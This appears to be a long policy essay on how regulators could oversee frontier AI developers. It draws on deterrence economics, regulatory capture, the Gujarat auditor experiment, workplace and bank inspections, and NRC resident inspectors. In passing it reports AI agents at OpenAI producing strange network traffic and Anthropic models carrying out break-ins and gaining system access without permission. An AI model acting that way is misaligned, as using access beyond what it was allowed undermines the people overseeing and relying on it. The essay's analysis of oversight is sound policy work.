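An independent authority still has to get firms to obey it, and it has to stay independent when they try to influence it. Economists and legal scholars have studied both problems since the 1960s, mostly in the regulation of polluters, railways and electricity companies. Frontier developers have much the same incentives as these firms, but more money and faster product cycles.

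### When a fine deters

The usual starting point is *Crime and Punishment*, a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker (reprinted as Becker 1974). It assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to get more out of it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this assumption, a firm complies with a rule if the chance of detection (*p*) multiplied by the penalty (*F*) is greater than the gain from breaking the rule (*G*).

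In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) set the benchmark penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If an act does $1,000 of harm and offenders have a 25% chance of being caught, the fine should be $4,000, so that the expected fine equals the harm. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters just as well and saves money on inspectors. The benchmark is meant to deter only acts that do more harm than the firm gains from them. A firm that gains more than the harm it does will still go ahead, which may be tolerable for minor pollution but is hard to accept if the harm is a large number of deaths.

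Penalties under New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers that takes effect in January 2027, can be far smaller than the gain from breaking it. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), violations include failing to publish a required document and failing to report an incident. If a developer could launch a model one month sooner by skipping a required document, and that month were worth $300 million, the gain would be 300 times the maximum penalty for a first violation.

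The $300 million is illustrative but realistic. Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue averages $5.6 billion a month (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). If a new model added 5% to sales, a month's delay would cost $280 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving customers costs money and some would buy later.

The table compares several penalties with that $300 million gain. The revenue row uses the annual rate of about $81 billion reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

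| Penalty | Expected cost if detection is certain | Expected cost at a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum first fine | $1 million | $0.25 million |
| Maximum fines if each of 30 days counted as a violation | $88 million | $22 million |
| Loss of 2% of a year's revenue | $1,620 million | $405 million |
| Five-month stop, at $300 million a month | $1,500 million | $375 million |

Even if the developer knew it would be caught, the first fine would take back only a third of one per cent of the gain. Better detection can't fix this, because *p*, the probability of being caught, cannot go above 1. A company with revenue of $81 billion a year takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes.

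Real managers also act on the odds of punishment they perceive, which may be far from the true odds. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, although his formula gives no obvious reason for this. If this view is right, frequent inspections deter more than the formula predicts, at least when the penalty is large enough to matter.

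Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence too, because they make obeying the rule less worthwhile. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, if an overseer clears 20% of the guilty firms it investigates and penalises 10% of the innocent ones, its penalties have only 70% of their full deterrent effect.

Polinsky and Shavell also explain why an overseer should penalize firms less when they report their own violations. If a hidden violation carries a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $100. Reducing the fine to $95 for a firm that reports itself gives it a reason to come forward, barely weakens deterrence and saves the overseer a search. Self-reporting matters a good deal for frontier AI because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

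### Reputation, liability and the power to stop

Bad publicity can cost a developer far more than the fine. In the example, losing 2% of a year's revenue would deter the violation even at a 25% chance of detection. An evaluator that can only publish its findings may therefore have more influence than a prosecutor who can seek a $1 million fine. But publicity deters only if customers hear about the violation and care, so a developer that can edit the evaluator's report has some control over its own punishment.

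Legal liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, including harm that no rule anticipated, but it works badly for the largest accidents. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since they cannot lose more than they have. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Frontier developers are much richer than Shavell's company, but the worst accidents people fear from AI would bankrupt any of them.

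Compulsory insurance is the obvious fix, and Shavell finds that it helps if insurers can see how careful their customers are. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has fitted a safety device, but it may be unable to tell how well a nuclear operator trains its staff, in which case insurance can make the operator less careful. An insurer of AI developers would probably need to hire its own evaluators.

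Governments can also penalise a dangerous act before it does any harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. Charging the owner $1 million for using the tank deters its use as much as charging $10 million after a spill, and the owner is more likely to have $1 million. So when the possible damage exceeds what a firm could pay, there is an economic case for inspecting the firm beforehand as well as suing it afterwards.

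Stop authority differs from all of these because it takes away what the firm wanted. Polinsky and Shavell call this incapacitation and compare it to removing a driving licence. If an overseer blocks the early launch, the developer never gets its extra month. This works even on managers who sincerely believe their model is safe and whom no fine would deter. But a mistaken stop keeps a useful product from customers, so Polinsky and Shavell would reserve incapacitation for cases where the expected harm exceeds the cost of preventing it.

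All of this assumes an enforcer who wants what is best for the public. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this in their conclusion and say that economists had paid relatively little attention to enforcers with interests of their own.

### Capture, and how to prove it

In the best-known account of self-interested regulation, *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". His explanation was that companies have more reason than voters to pay attention to regulation. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, but each voter lost too little to study the matter, while oil companies gained enough to lobby hard and support helpful politicians. Stigler expected industries to ask above all for rules that keep out new competitors.

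His evidence included limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railway journeys were long, since trucks could not yet compete over those distances.

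If Stigler is right, frontier developers are likely to favour licensing rules that only the largest companies can afford to meet. He also thought it pointless to preach to regulators, and argued that a government that wants them to behave differently has to reward them for something other than serving the industry.

Stigler's claim is too sweeping. ProMarket's fifty-year reassessment lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses, and Stigler himself called his results on occupational licensing "not robust". He also says little about what happens inside the regulator.

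Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, model the relationship between Congress, a regulatory agency and a firm. The agency sometimes learns something Congress does not know, such as that the firm's costs are lower than it admits. The firm profits from Congress's ignorance, so it can afford to reward the agency for keeping quiet, perhaps with the prospect of good jobs later. In the working-paper version, they reject the idea that the highest bidder simply captures the regulator. A group has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance.

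One remedy for collusion between inspectors and firms is to reduce what the firm stands to gain or lose from the regulator's decision, which makes an inspector's silence worth less to the firm. But lower stakes also weaken deterrence. Raising the penalty for hiding a dangerous model from $1 million to $1 billion gives the developer more reason to obey, but it also makes an inspector's silence worth up to $1 billion to the developer. An overseer with large penalties therefore needs stronger protection for whoever reports the facts. Showing the same evidence to two separate bodies would help, because the developer would have to persuade both to stay silent.

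In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people diagnose capture far too easily. Scholars have long cited as evidence of capture an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission and predicted that it would come to share the railways' view. But a prediction by an interested party doesn't show that the commission did so.

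Carpenter and Moss say a claim of capture needs three things: a defensible account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good. Capture can tighten rules to keep out newcomers, but it can also loosen them, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture".

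The RAISE Act is a good test of this standard. New York cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, which suits developers. But according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the cut also brought the penalties closer to California's, and a legislature might want that for its own reasons. To show corrosive capture, a critic would need evidence that developers pushed for the cut, that their pressure helped cause it, and that the public is worse off.

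This standard suits a historian but is too strict for someone designing an institution. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases, because firms rarely document their intentions. The standard also excludes an overseer who drifts towards a company's view without the company planning it. An evaluator who eats lunch with a developer's engineers every day may start to share their assumptions about which risks are serious. An institution can decide to rotate staff without first proving that this has happened.

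### Why auditors shade their reports

An auditor chosen and paid by the firm it audits has a financial reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers it a bribe. Suppose an auditor makes $4 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A harsh report might cost it that $20 million. Approving a doubtful safety claim might carry a 2% chance of a scandal that costs the auditor $200 million, which is an expected loss of $4 million. With these invented numbers, a harsh report could cost the auditor five times as much as leniency.

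Few auditors would make this calculation consciously. But much of their work is judgement calls, such as whether a test was thorough enough or a weakness is serious, and an auditor can settle each one in the client's favour without writing anything false. Competition makes the problem worse, because if developers choose their auditors, strict audit firms lose business to lenient ones even if nobody ever changes an opinion to please a client.

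The main counterargument is that auditors sell credibility, so an auditor known to be lenient has little to offer clients. This argument has some force where an auditor has hundreds of clients and its mistakes soon come to light. But an auditor of frontier AI would have only a handful of possible clients, and a danger it missed could stay hidden for years.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own checkers. They also borrow a test from NASA, where a team with its own technical staff, managers and budget checks safety-critical software. Researchers working with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat have tested the prediction that auditors report more honestly when the audited firm no longer chooses or pays them.

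### The escalation ladder

The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a less adversarial approach in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They observe that firms break rules for different reasons. Some are ignorant or careless, and a regulator who punishes them at once will make them defensive. Others will exploit a regulator who relies only on persuasion. They therefore propose that the regulator start with advice and, if the firm does not respond, escalate to warnings, fines and finally suspension. When the firm cooperates, the regulator returns to milder measures.

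In this theory, the regulator and the firm play a repeated game. A firm may gain from cheating once, but it loses if the regulator then treats it more harshly in every later encounter. Both sides save money when the firm complies and the regulator leaves it alone.

Most of the ladder's effect comes from its top rung, even though the regulator hardly ever uses it. Suppose an overseer asks a developer for one more week of testing, and each week of delay costs the developer $75 million. If the developer thinks a refusal has a 10% chance of leading to a three-month stop, refusing has an expected cost of $90 million, so the developer will run the tests. If the worst possible outcome is a $1 million fine, the developer can easily ignore the same request. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that a warning has little effect if the recipient knows that no order will follow.

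The ladder is weakest against a danger that causes harm in the first round, when the overseer is still giving advice. A ladder for frontier AI would have to let the overseer skip steps in an emergency, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would set a time limit for each step.

Responsive regulation also needs officials who have wide discretion and know the firm well, and these are the officials a firm can most easily win over. Ayres and Braithwaite argue in *Tripartism* that the standard protections against capture, which are limiting discretion, rotating staff and having each agency cover several industries, all make it harder for a regulator and a firm to build trust.

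Their solution is to give a third party, a public-interest group such as an environmental charity, a seat in the negotiations and all the information that the regulator has. The group can also take the firm to court if the regulator won't. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, the regulator no longer has private information that the firm would reward it for hiding. The regulator can still make a sensible bargain with the firm, for instance by overlooking a trivial breach in return for a real improvement in safety, but it has to do so in front of a group that would object to a bad one.

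The group might have its own agenda, or the industry might win it over too. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a review of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that they underestimate how many ways interest groups can exert influence. In AI, it is also unclear who should get the seat, since many of the people with the right knowledge have worked for a developer or hope to. Each extra person with full access could also leak information. A government could make the seat temporary and let other groups compete for it, which would at least give the holder a reason to stay alert.

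*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that officials should have this much discretion only where no other form of regulation can do the job, supervision could succeed, and the goal outweighs the risks of trusting them. It concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that nothing else would work, which is hard to establish when governments have tried so few alternatives.

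### When the overseer learns too slowly

An honest overseer with a credible power to stop a firm can still fail if it acts too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this argument from cybernetics, the study of control systems. To control something, a person has to observe it, compare it with what they intended, and correct the difference while the correction can still change the outcome. A thermostat that took a day to read the temperature would heat the house at the wrong times, even with a good boiler.

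An overseer's response time is the sum of several delays. Suppose an overseer takes three weeks to learn of a model's strange behaviour, four to understand it, two to decide what to do and one to enforce the decision. If the model can do irreversible damage in six weeks, this ten-week response comes too late, even if the overseer has full legal power to act. Noticing and understanding the problem take seven of the ten weeks, and stronger legal powers would do little to shorten that time.

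OpenAI followed this pattern when it took eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing. Even with every power described in this section, a regulator who relied on the company's reports could have had no reason to act until the summer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unanswered questions about one model that a developer carries into the next. They want each developer to state in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. They don't claim that a review must be quicker than the training run, since a long review can be poor and a short one excellent. They also concede that such a rule doesn't remove discretion. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a finished check, and developers will have an interest in that decision.

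A developer's incentives depend on what happens when a review runs late. If the launch goes ahead unless the overseer objects in time, the developer gains by answering questions slowly. If the launch has to wait, the developer has a strong reason to hand over its documents quickly, but a slow or timid overseer can cost it $300 million a month. Requiring developers to wait is easiest to justify for steps that nobody can undo. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone with a copy can go on using it.

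## Experiments on auditors and inspectors

Economic theory predicts that auditors will be lenient with the clients who hire and pay them. Four economists tested this in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, by changing who chose and paid the auditors of several hundred factories. Other researchers have studied workplace inspectors and bank examiners, mostly using cases where chance or an administrative rule had already split firms into comparable groups.

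### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and the boiler gases, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original scheme, the factory picked the auditor and paid the bill. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factory owners all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

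*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the rules for 233 factories, chosen at random from 473. The other 240 stayed under the old rules. The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
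2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not where they would happen.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

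Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the college staff to some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the college staff found 59% over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which made the factories look compliant without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

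The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to it than at factories that had hired it. So Gujarat needed to stop rewarding its auditors for lying, rather than find more honest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, where 39% of the auditors' soot and dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

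About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules, and it roughly halves if the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

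Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's power over 70% of the time when it found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a factory was just over it. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them, which suggests that independent AI evaluators may not be enough without a regulator that acts on their findings.

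The main limitation is that the four changes were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. The evidence on individual changes is only suggestive, because it comes from comparisons that were not randomised. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and only at factories under the new rules. Audit firms also became more accurate at factories under the old rules once they had seen a back-check at one of those factories. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a flat fee would do little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment without back-checks would leave room for bribes. They also point out that they measured only two years, and that the back-checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

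By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. In 2015 Gujarat began randomly assigning auditors to factories across the state. According to J-PAL, software now makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence them.

### More inspections or better-aimed ones

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment that the same team ran alongside the first, this time on the regulator's own inspectors. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for some factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

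The extra visits probably had little effect because they went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half the factories less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In estimates from a model fitted to these data, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model being right, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits was measured directly in the experiment. The regulator also had poor information about which factories were polluting, so better monitoring would have improved its targeting further.

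The two experiments are compatible. A lottery is a good way to decide who audits a firm, because it stops the firm from choosing a friend, but a bad way to decide where an inspector should look, because it ignores what the inspector knows. An AI overseer that could only run a fixed list of tests would have had no reason to ask about the strange network traffic at OpenAI in May 2026.

Random inspections did more good in California. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These estimates are imprecise, and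 the data are consistent with reductions as small as 2% for injuries and 8% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt sales or employment. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that there was evidence the reductions lasted at least five years.

Random visits worked in California but barely worked in Gujarat, possibly because a first visit in years teaches managers more than an extra visit does. The Gujarat experiment added visits to existing ones, and the dirtiest factories already saw inspectors often, whereas the California comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection. Neither study tested this explanation.

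The California study was a little less rigorous than a clinical trial, which Levine compared it to. The agency picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it had picked from, so they had to build their own comparison group. For this reason, the US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as "moderate" in a review of the study. The sample also included only single-site firms, with an average of 34 employees.

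Levine and his colleagues measured injuries by counting workers' compensation claims rather than the entries in firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs that American firms keep and order firms to fill them, so an inspection can appear to have caused injuries. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Inspectors do not influence compensation claims in this way. Anyone studying AI incidents would face the same problem, and an AI overseer that judged itself by the number of incidents developers disclosed would seem to be failing once it got them to report more fully.

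Better targeting might help in workplace safety too. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a large trial of federal inspections that the three researchers went on to run at workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. An early paper on targeting, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used machine learning to predict where inspections would do the most good. It estimated that choosing workplaces this way could prevent 66% more injuries at the inspected sites for the same money. No agency had tried the method in the field when the researchers made this projection.

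### Firms that inspectors never visit

The California study could not measure how the threat of an inspection affects firms that never receive one. Phillip Lamoreaux came closer to measuring this effect for auditors in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, is supposed to inspect foreign audit firms whose clients are listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux found that audit firms the PCAOB could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. However, countries that turn away foreign inspectors may differ from the others in ways that also affect audits.

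Publicity can have even wider effects. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing a press release whenever it fined a workplace at least $40,000. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* reports that the releases went to local media and trade publications. The threshold created a natural experiment, because a workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA issued a press release only for the first.

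Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how a press release about one workplace affected others. The others complied much better with the rules, and their workers suffered fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seem to have wanted to avoid trouble with their own workers, which may limit how far the result generalizes. In its summary of the study, the American Economic Association warns that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

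After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models and found some, an anecdote consistent with Johnson's result. AI researchers are also hard to replace, so a developer may have more reason than most employers to worry about what its staff read in the news. But OSHA wrote the press releases and the fined company could not edit them, so Johnson's result is not evidence that reports a developer can redact would have the same effect.

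### Lenient examiners and absent ones

Bank supervision is closer than factory inspection to what has been proposed for AI developers, because bank examiners judge whether a firm is taking dangerous risks before anything has gone wrong. Two studies have used chance features of American law and politics to estimate how much difference examiners make.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave to the same banks under the same rules. The examiners took turns on a schedule set by law, so the banks could not choose who came or when. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. Banks also reported more bad loans when federal examiners were in charge, presumably because those examiners made them admit to the loans.

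In an earlier version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2013) found that the more lenient state examiners were towards a bank, compared with federal ones, the more likely the bank was to get into severe trouble later. A difference between examiners does not by itself prove that the lenient ones are wrong, but this finding is fairly good evidence that the tougher ratings contained real information.

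The reasons state examiners were softer are less clear. In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences to industry capture and staff characteristics. A year later, they attributed the gap to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, including the "revolving door" in which examiners go easy on banks that might hire them. Cooling-off periods for AI evaluators may still be sensible, but they would not stop an official from going easy on a developer because it employs many people nearby.

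The second study examines what happened when a region lost most of its supervisors. In the 1980s the federal body that supervised savings and loans (banks that mainly made home loans) moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the department quit instead of moving. Two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

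*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares institutions in the affected region with those in other regions, where supervision did not change. The rules stayed the same in all regions. Institutions in the affected region made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and failed more often. Their failures also cost more, partly because the depleted office took longer to close insolvent institutions.

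In 1986 federal regulators in Washington sent in 250 supervisors and examiners from other regions for six weeks. In an earlier version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) report that the extra risk-taking then stopped. This makes it harder to attribute the whole episode to the regional economy, the obvious alternative explanation given that oil prices collapsed around the same time and Texas suffered badly.

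The case shows that firms can respond to a gap in supervision within a couple of years, even when the rules stay the same. A legislature could undo most of an AI law's effect without amending it, by moving the regulator's office or letting staff salaries fall behind. The case is extreme, however, and does not show that doubling a well-staffed team would make banks safer.

### Which changes the evidence supports

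The evidence is strongest for the whole Gujarat package, in which someone other than the audited firm picks the auditor and handles the payment, and someone else repeats part of the work. The experiment does not support adopting only the least disruptive piece, a common fund, because it never tested a fund on its own.

One strong study supports publicity, which is also inexpensive. There is good evidence that withdrawing steady attention does harm, but weaker evidence on how much attention is enough. Adding inspections has the least support, unless inspectors can decide where to go.

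Letting outsiders choose the auditor would be a big break with normal practice. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. They also suggested adjusting the design for complicated businesses. A pollution auditor can learn enough about a dye works in a day, but an auditor who needs months to understand a company, as one clearly would with a frontier AI developer, should probably stay for several years before the next random assignment.

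### Why the results may not carry over to AI

None of these studies involved an AI company, and the first difficulty in applying them to AI is the small number of companies. The Gujarat experiment included 473 factories and, in its first year, 42 audit firms. Only twelve AI companies had published a safety framework by the end of 2025.

In Gujarat, an audit reform cut false reports of compliance from 29% to about 5%. Suppose a regulator made an equally effective reform to the audits of six out of twelve AI developers, then checked one report from each of the twelve. There would still be almost a one-in-four chance that the reformed group looked no better than the other, which could easily lead a government to drop a reform that works.

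A better experiment would randomise tests rather than companies, since there are few developers but each runs many tests on every new model. An overseer could randomly choose which tests a second team repeats, or randomly assign some tests to an evaluator the developer chose and others to one it did not. This would be much like the comparison of Gujarati audit firms under both sets of rules, and a handful of developers would be enough to start.

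Harm was also much easier to count in the older studies, which had enough injuries in California and enough failed savings and loans in the Dallas region to compare groups. Researchers cannot wait for a comparable number of AI catastrophes, but they could count smaller failures, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without permission. However, an oversight measure that prevents many small failures may do nothing about the worst ones. In Gujarat, the average improvement hid how little most factories had changed.

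Measurement may be the most fundamental problem. Back-checks work for pollution because two teams can sample the same pipe for the same chemical with the same equipment, and compare the results with a legal limit. Two competent teams testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack may disagree because one of them wrote better prompts or gave the model better tools. A bonus for matching the second team's results, as in Gujarat, could therefore penalise an evaluator for finding a danger that the second team missed. Penalising evaluators only for missing dangers that the second team found would probably be safer, although it might encourage them to raise too many alarms.

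Unlike a boiler, an AI system may also change substantially in the ten days after an audit. However, a developer can save an exact copy of a model and its software for a second team to test months later, whereas nobody can go back and measure last month's smoke. The overseer would need some way to confirm that the copy matches what the developer was running at the time of the audit.

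## How resident inspectors and bank examiners work

The US government already assigns staff permanently to some private firms whose mistakes could be disastrous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and federal bank regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks. People who want similar oversight of frontier AI usually have one of these programs in mind, but the two work quite differently.

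### An office inside the plant

The NRC began the resident programme in 1978 to learn more about conditions at plants and to check operators' work for itself. According to an NRC backgrounder from December 2022, there were about 150 residents, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and listen to employees who have safety concerns.

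The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the plant's owner to give resident inspectors a rent-free office for their exclusive use, with heating, air conditioning and cleaning. The more recent text on FindLaw suggests 250 square feet and gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have passed the usual identity and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

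The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a manual in force since July, assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A site should not go more than three consecutive working days without inspector coverage. At least 50 hours of inspection a year must fall at night, on weekends or on holidays, and inspectors should avoid a predictable pattern. Residents also keep working during federal government shutdowns.

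Even so, inspectors see only small samples of what happens at a plant. Under the manual, they choose samples by risk rather than at random, which fits the evidence from Gujarat that inspectors do more good when they decide where to look. They also leave minor findings to the owner to fix and don't track them, though they may include them in a twice-yearly review of trends. This saves time in an industry where it is fairly well understood which faults matter. Copying the rule for AI would be risky, because in May 2026 OpenAI's strange network traffic could easily have passed for a minor finding.

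### Keeping residents independent

In 1980 Congress worried that resident inspectors would lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff (NRC 1999). The NRC responded in part by limiting residents to five years at one site. Budget pressure later led it to extend the limit to seven years (NRC 1998). In 2025 the commissioners raised it to ten because they had trouble filling the posts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). The stated reasons for the two extensions, budget and staffing, are unrelated to how long an inspector stays objective.

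Resident inspector posts are still hard to fill. Seven resident offices fell below 90% of their planned staffing in 2025, according to an NRC self-assessment. A 2026 NRC job advertisement for senior residents mentions a possible 15% retention bonus and, for a plant in Minnesota, a one-off relocation payment of 30% of annual pay.

Other protections have smaller drawbacks. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, each resident spends at least a week a year inspecting another site. Where practicable, a manager watches each inspector at work once a year and records whether the inspector remains objective. The NRC defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism. Senior managers also ask plant executives for feedback, which may expose an inspector with a grudge but also lets the plant complain about one who is merely tough.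 Residents should avoid social events with plant employees and must disclose any existing relationships with them.

### From a Green finding to a shutdown

A resident inspector cannot close a plant alone, and even starting enforcement action requires approval from regional managers. The NRC first grades a finding Green, White, Yellow or Red. For many reactor problems, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase below one in a million is Green, and one above one in 10,000 is Red.

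These grades and the performance figures that owners report each quarter determine which of five columns the plant falls into. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the consequences of each column.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings the owner identified itself | Baseline inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | The owner explains the cause, and the NRC inspects the explanation |
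| 3 | One Yellow result | The NRC also checks how far the problem extends, and senior officials meet the owner |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Outside review of safety culture, a meeting with the commissioners and possible orders, including a shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC no longer trusts the owner to protect the public | Shutdown order and possible loss of the licence |

Most of the steps in this escalation process are fixed in advance. An official who wants to depart from them needs approval from the NRC's top manager, who must tell the commissioners. A plant owner therefore knows roughly what to expect, and an official who is friendly with the owner cannot quietly skip a step. The NRC can still act at once in an emergency, because the manual does not limit its legal powers.

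In January 2026 the commissioners made the ladder more lenient. They decided that several White results would no longer add up to a place in Column 3, and that White findings an owner identifies itself would not count towards its column, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Exempting self-identified findings follows Polinsky and Shavell's advice to go easier on firms that report themselves. The decision to stop adding up White results is harder to defend, since several small failures at one plant may have a common cause.

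In March the NRC cut inspections further. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38%, including changes made in 2025 and changes to security inspections, and cites the industry's improved performance. Engineering inspections were cut the most. They had averaged 280 hours a year, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), and the commissioners replaced them with one inspection every three years. At 175 hours each, the new inspections average about 58 hours a year, a fall of nearly four-fifths. The NRC also plans to stop supplying the mock attackers who test plants' security, and instead to observe exercises that plant owners run.

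Plants may well be safe enough to need less inspection, but inspection may be part of why they are safe, and nobody can tell from the safety record alone. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (March 2026) orders a review of the engineering change after 24 months and lets staff restore inspections if safety declines significantly. It also says the agency's focus is shifting "from oversight to licensing".

### Ratings the public never sees

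Two federal agencies do most of the supervision of the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own them. OCC examiners have a legal right to examine all of a bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. Large banks also send supervisors internal figures, some daily, and supervisors spend most of their time reading these reports. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest holding companies.

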